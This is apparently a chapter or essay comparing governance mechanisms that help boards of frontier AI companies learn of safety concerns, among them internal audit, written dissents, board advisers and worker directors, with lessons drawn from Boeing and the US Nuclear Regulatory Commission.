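The proposals address two failures. Directors may lack information, or they may have it and be unwilling to act. OpenAI's directors in 2023 were willing to dismiss Sam Altman but had checked little of the evidence against him. If the stockholders' allegations were true, Boeing's directors had good reason to act after the first 737 MAX crash but put off their own investigation. Better reports would have helped OpenAI's board more than Boeing's at that stage.

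| Proposal | What directors would learn | Who could block it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whether they can trust management's account of the risks | Executives who influence the auditors' budget or careers | Scarce specialists, slower releases |
| Chief risk officer with direct access | How large the risks are | A chief executive who sets the officer's pay | Friction among executives |
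| Ethics board | Outside advice, and concerns from staff | Managers who don't consult it | Members' time, risk of leaks |
| Advisers employed by a board committee | An independent reading of the tests | Managers who restrict access to models | Salaries, more people with access to secrets |
| Written dissents | What staff dispute about a release | Managers who discourage the writers | Reading time |
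| Outside evaluators who also report to directors | What an independent test found | The company, which sets the terms of access | Fees, security risk |
| Directors elected by workers | What colleagues tell their representatives | Stockholders who refuse the change | Investors share control |

### Auditors and risk officers

Internal audit is a team that checks whether a company's controls work and reports to its directors, usually through their audit committee. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes it from the chief risk officer, the senior executive in charge of managing risk. The risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells the board how reliable that assessment is. An auditor who routinely compared test reports with the models about to ship could have found the mismatch at Ines's company without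 her help.

Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports. Staff may trust auditors more because they don't answer to management, and sensitive details stay inside the company because auditors work for it. He concedes that this is not a typical job for auditors.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce experts, can delay a release and produces findings that go out of date quickly. Auditing governance, which includes how concerns move upward and who can override a safety decision, is cheaper and its findings stay valid for longer. A company could therefore start by having auditors trace twenty past concerns to see where each one ended. Gomez and colleagues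 based their comparison on argument because they had no audits at AI companies to measure.

When Schuett wrote, no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but the link may exist because well-run companies are more willing to pay for good auditors. He also expects audits to delay releases. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release, and he thinks auditors might have added weeks or months by finding flaws in the methods. Yearly audits, however, could be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so about three models could ship between audits.

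Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, as Schuett acknowledges, and they can do the same to a chief risk officer. An officer who meets directors privately may still soften the message if the chief executive decides the officer's bonus. Direct access to the board is much more useful if only the board can dismiss the officer or cut their pay.

Some evidence from banking suggests that the reporting line matters. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board did better in the financial crisis, measured by stock returns and profits, than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Those measures are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, and banks that were already cautious may have been more likely to have the officer report to the board.

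### Ethics boards, advisers and outside evaluators

An ethics board is a panel that advises a company but has none of the legal powers of a board of directors. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that such a panel could take a whistleblower's case to the directors' risk committee and advise the whistleblower on legal help. They think this role is promising but delicate, and warn that the panel could easily make things worse.

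Such panels have a discouraging record. Google shut one down a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members. Axon, which makes tasers, kept its panel for three years and then announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting it. Nine of the eleven members resigned, and any employee who had relied on the panel to pass on concerns would have needed to find someone else. Schuett and colleagues also think that an ethics board adds little to the review of risk management at a company that already has good internal auditors.

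Advisers employed by a board committee would be harder to bypass if they had their own access to models and test logs. Audit committees of listed companies can already hire advisers at the company's expense, whereas OpenAI's safety committee has no known staff. Even at $2 million each, three specialists would cost $6 million a year, far less than the hundreds of millions it costs to develop a leading system. Security is a bigger drawback than the expense, because each adviser is another person who could leak or lose confidential information. Advisers might also hope for a job at the company later, but a waiting period before they could join would discourage this. No frontier AI company is known to have tried this proposal, so the case for it rests on reasoning and the precedent of audit committees.

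Outside evaluators already test many models before release. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such checks cover governance or whether a company follows its own safety framework. The evaluators' contracts could require them to send directors the same report that managers get, on the same day. This would cost almost nothing and would stop managers from choosing which results to pass on, although the company would still decide what the evaluators may see. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours that would protect outside evaluators from legal action over their testing.

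Evaluators can also learn about concerns when they interview staff. But after Tomek Korbak's dismissal, OpenAI's employees may want written rules before they say much. Directors could also receive too many overlapping reports. Schuett describes "assurance fatigue" in boards whose auditors, compliance staff and outside reviewers all work separately, and recommends that these groups combine their reports where they can.

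### Written dissents at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two formal procedures for technical disagreement. Under its non-concurrence process, an employee who objects to a draft decision explains why in writing, managers reply in writing, and both texts accompany the draft up the approval chain. Employees and contractors can file a differing professional opinion to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. Three people review the opinion, one of them chosen by the person who filed it, and a senior manager then decides. The person who filed it can appeal, in most cases to the agency's top staff official.

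Michael Peck, formerly the senior resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, filed a differing opinion in 2013. He argued that the reactors should shut down until their owner showed that important equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his view and then, in September 2014, his appeal. It may well have been right, but his argument reached people who had the authority to act on it and who had to answer it. The process took more than a year, so a company that copied it would need a much faster version for releases.

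Non-concurrence is the better model for a launch because staff raise objections before the decision. A frontier AI company could attach any dissent, unedited, to the release recommendation and send both to a board committee. Anthropic already gives directors internal feedback along with its Risk Reports, though only after executives have approved them. A regulator is an imperfect comparison because its managers have no product to sell and federal employees are harder to dismiss than most workers in Silicon Valley. A company would have to protect dissenters' pay and assignments as well as their jobs.

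### Directors elected by workers

In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) argues that AI workers understand the risks sooner and better than regulators do, and that protecting whistleblowers is too weak a response. She proposes that workers elect a second chamber alongside the investors' board. The two would choose top management together, and either could veto the company's main strategic decisions. She and Julie Battilana have also called this a dual majority board.

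In some large German companies, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which oversees management, but the investors choose the chair, who can break a tie. Many smaller German companies reserve a third of the seats for workers.

Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the one-third rule in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). In August 1994 Germany abolished the rule for newly founded stock corporations but kept it for existing ones, which let them compare companies founded shortly before and after the change. Worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, and investment was, if anything, higher where they sat on the board. This is good evidence against the fear that worker directors take money out of a company at the expense of its future. It is only indirect evidence about safety, because the study did not measure whether warnings reached the board, and the other directors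 can always outvote worker directors who hold a third of the seats.

Volkswagen's experience is a reason for caution about relying on worker directors to bring staff concerns to the board. Workers' representatives held half the seats on its supervisory board while it sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Some of its engineers knew about the software, but there is no public sign that they told the worker directors. Engineers may be as reluctant to admit a problem to an elected colleague as to a manager.

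Another difference between staff at AI companies and German factory workers is that the AI staff own valuable shares. Most of OpenAI's employees backed Altman against the directors in 2023, and representatives they elected might have done the same. A worker director would probably tell the board more about daily work, but might vote for a fast release.

### Boeing after the settlement

Boeing adopted several of these mechanisms when it settled the stockholders' suit that Zurn had allowed to proceed. According to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, the company agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to keep at least three such directors. It also agreed to a five-year ombudsperson programme, in which a neutral official hears employees' concerns in confidence.

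The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022) adds that the board's safety committee would get reports at least twice a year, with information about submissions to Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel. The ombudsperson would mainly help employees who inspect and certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and would take their concerns to the chief aerospace safety officer. That officer is a manager, so the concerns still went through management, although Boeing says the ombudsperson also reports to the board's committee.

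One stockholder objected that insurers would pay the whole $237.5 million Boeing settlement and the directors would pay nothing. His lawyer said that Dennis Muilenburg, the former chief executive, had left with $62 million, and that even $1 million from him would have sent a different signal. The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that a settlement funded by the insurers could not also have required personal payments.

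Two years later, a panel that Congress had ordered published its findings in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. Its members had conducted more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. They were not assessing the settlement, but much of what they found bears on it:

- Senior management and other staff had very different impressions of the company's safety culture.
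- A manager could end up investigating a report from within their own reporting chain.
- Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers.
- The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved what managers heard.
- People who reported a concern did not always learn the outcome.

Directors could therefore have received every report the settlement required and still missed most staff concerns, because the reports drew on a channel that staff tended to avoid. California's quarterly reports also depend on staff using an official channel. The panel's remedy was to require managers to log the safety concerns they hear informally, which an AI company could copy with little effort.

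In January 2024, shortly before the panel finished, a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. MPR News' *Business and Economic News* (2025) reported that accident investigators blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight, along with ineffective FAA inspections. The FAA later proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who certified aircraft to sign off a 737 MAX against the colleague's judgement so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The ombudsperson was already in place by then, but it isn't known whether the colleague asked for help.

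Surveys of the employees who do this certification work are more encouraging. According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), the share who had perceived interference in the previous year fell from 13.9% in 2022 to 12.1% in 2023 and 8.9% in 2024. An outside company ran the surveys under FAA oversight. About two-thirds of the staff responded in 2024, so the 8.9% still represents roughly 50 people. The ombudsperson may have helped, but Boeing also moved these employees under different supervisors, and the surveys can't separate the effects of the two changes. Fear is harder to track, but in Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2023* (2023), 24.1% of respondents to the 2022 survey worried about retaliation for reporting.

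Boeing changed who handles complaints only after the door plug accident and the panel's review. It stopped assigning Speak Up reports to the submitter's direct manager and let employees track their own reports. Reports rose by 220% in 2024. Staff may have trusted the channel more, or the accident may have given them more to report. The settlement fairly quickly changed who sat on the board and what paperwork it received, but staff's willingness to use the channel took longer to change and depended on details the settlement had not covered.

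### One doubtful test in two companies

Farid is an engineer who maintains a cybersecurity test of 50 tasks. His company's framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 15, and the company's new model has solved six. Farid notices that 19 of the failed attempts ended only because they hit a time limit. He picks five of them at random and reruns them with more time, and the model solves three. If it solved the other 14 at the same rate, the total would be about 17. But five is a small sample, so the true total could plausibly be from 11 to 22.

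In an ordinary company, Farid tells his manager. She reasonably replies that every earlier model had the same time limit, so changing it now would spoil the comparison. She mentions the timeouts to the person preparing the release recommendation, who writes that the model scored well below the threshold despite "minor infrastructure issues". Directors read in one line that all test results were acceptable. Nobody has lied, and the company releases the model on schedule.

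The other company allows written dissents and has an adviser who works for the board's safety committee. Farid writes a page about the 19 timeouts and his five reruns, and says that rerunning the other 14 tasks would settle the matter. His manager adds her reply but can't edit his text. The adviser reads both the next morning. She agrees that the old time limit is useful for comparing models, but notes that an attacker would not stop when the time ran out. She reruns the 14 tasks over two days.

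If the model solves two of them, the total is 11 and the launch goes ahead on time. If it solves nine, the total is 18, and the directors know the recommendation was wrong.

The outcomes can differ because nobody in the second company could reduce Farid's page to three words. The dissent alone might not have been enough, because directors with no technical help would have seen two plausible arguments and probably sided with the more senior person. Without the dissent, an adviser might never have looked at the time limit. If the total is 18, the directors still have to insist on the safeguards while the chief executive tells them that a rival will launch next week.

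### Objections

Directors could receive more weak signals than they can review. If a company made 40 release decisions a year and each drew five dissents, the committee would receive 200. An adviser can sort these and bring directors the few that matter, but directors would then see only what the adviser selected. To guard against this, directors could get a list with one line on each dissent the adviser set aside, and read a small random sample of those in full.

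Managers may also become guarded, which is a more serious problem because the company could lose information it now has. A manager who expects directors to read every doubt may stop writing doubts down, or avoid ordering a test that could go badly. Boeing's experience suggests that this risk is realistic. The FAA's panel heard that some engineers hesitated to discuss compliance with colleagues who certified aircraft, and that heated discussions could look like interference. A company can reduce this risk, though probably not eliminate it, by limiting dissents to final recommendations, so that staff can argue freely over drafts, and by always including the manager's reply.

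Some employees will raise safety concerns to gain an advantage in other disputes, perhaps over a promotion or a rival team's budget. The motive hardly matters for a claim like Farid's, because the 14 tasks would give the same results even if he only wanted to embarrass a colleague. A company can ask each dissenter to name a test or document that would settle the question. That works less well for a complaint that the whole company is moving too fast, which may be sincere and important even though no test can settle it. Requiring signatures would deter frivolous dissents but also frightened employees, so the company would still need an anonymous channel.

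The last objection is that directors lack the expertise to judge. Appointing experts helps, though the other directors may then defer to them on every technical question. Boeing's settlement required such appointments, and the OpenAI Foundation has made them with Zico Kolter and, since September 2026, Paul Christiano. But directors often don't need to decide who is right. In Farid's case, they only have to decide whether a two-day check is worth a possible delay, and boards routinely make that kind of trade-off under uncertainty.

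### Information and will

Internal audit, risk officers, board advisers, written dissents and outside evaluators mainly give the board information. So does an ethics board, and Schuett and colleagues note that it usually cannot force directors to do anything. These mechanisms would be most useful to a board that wants to act on safety but doesn't know enough.

These proposals can indirectly strengthen directors' will to act, because a written dissent leaves a record that stockholders could cite in an oversight suit. The Boeing settlement suggests that this pressure is weaker than it looks, since the directors paid nothing themselves. Boeing also tied executives' pay to safety, but the FAA's panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of the annual bonus award for 2022.

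Ferreras's second chamber directly addresses the willingness to act on concerns by giving a veto to people who don't represent investors. It is also the proposal investors are least likely to accept, and it would make a company more cautious only if its workers wanted caution.

A smaller change would be a rule that no release goes ahead until the board's committee has answered every dissent in writing. At present, a launch usually proceeds if directors do nothing, but under this rule their silence would delay it, so managers who want the launch would have a reason to get directors to read the dissents. A deadline of perhaps five working days for the committee's answer would keep one employee from blocking a product indefinitely. The committee could still answer badly, but it would have to write down its reasons for going ahead.
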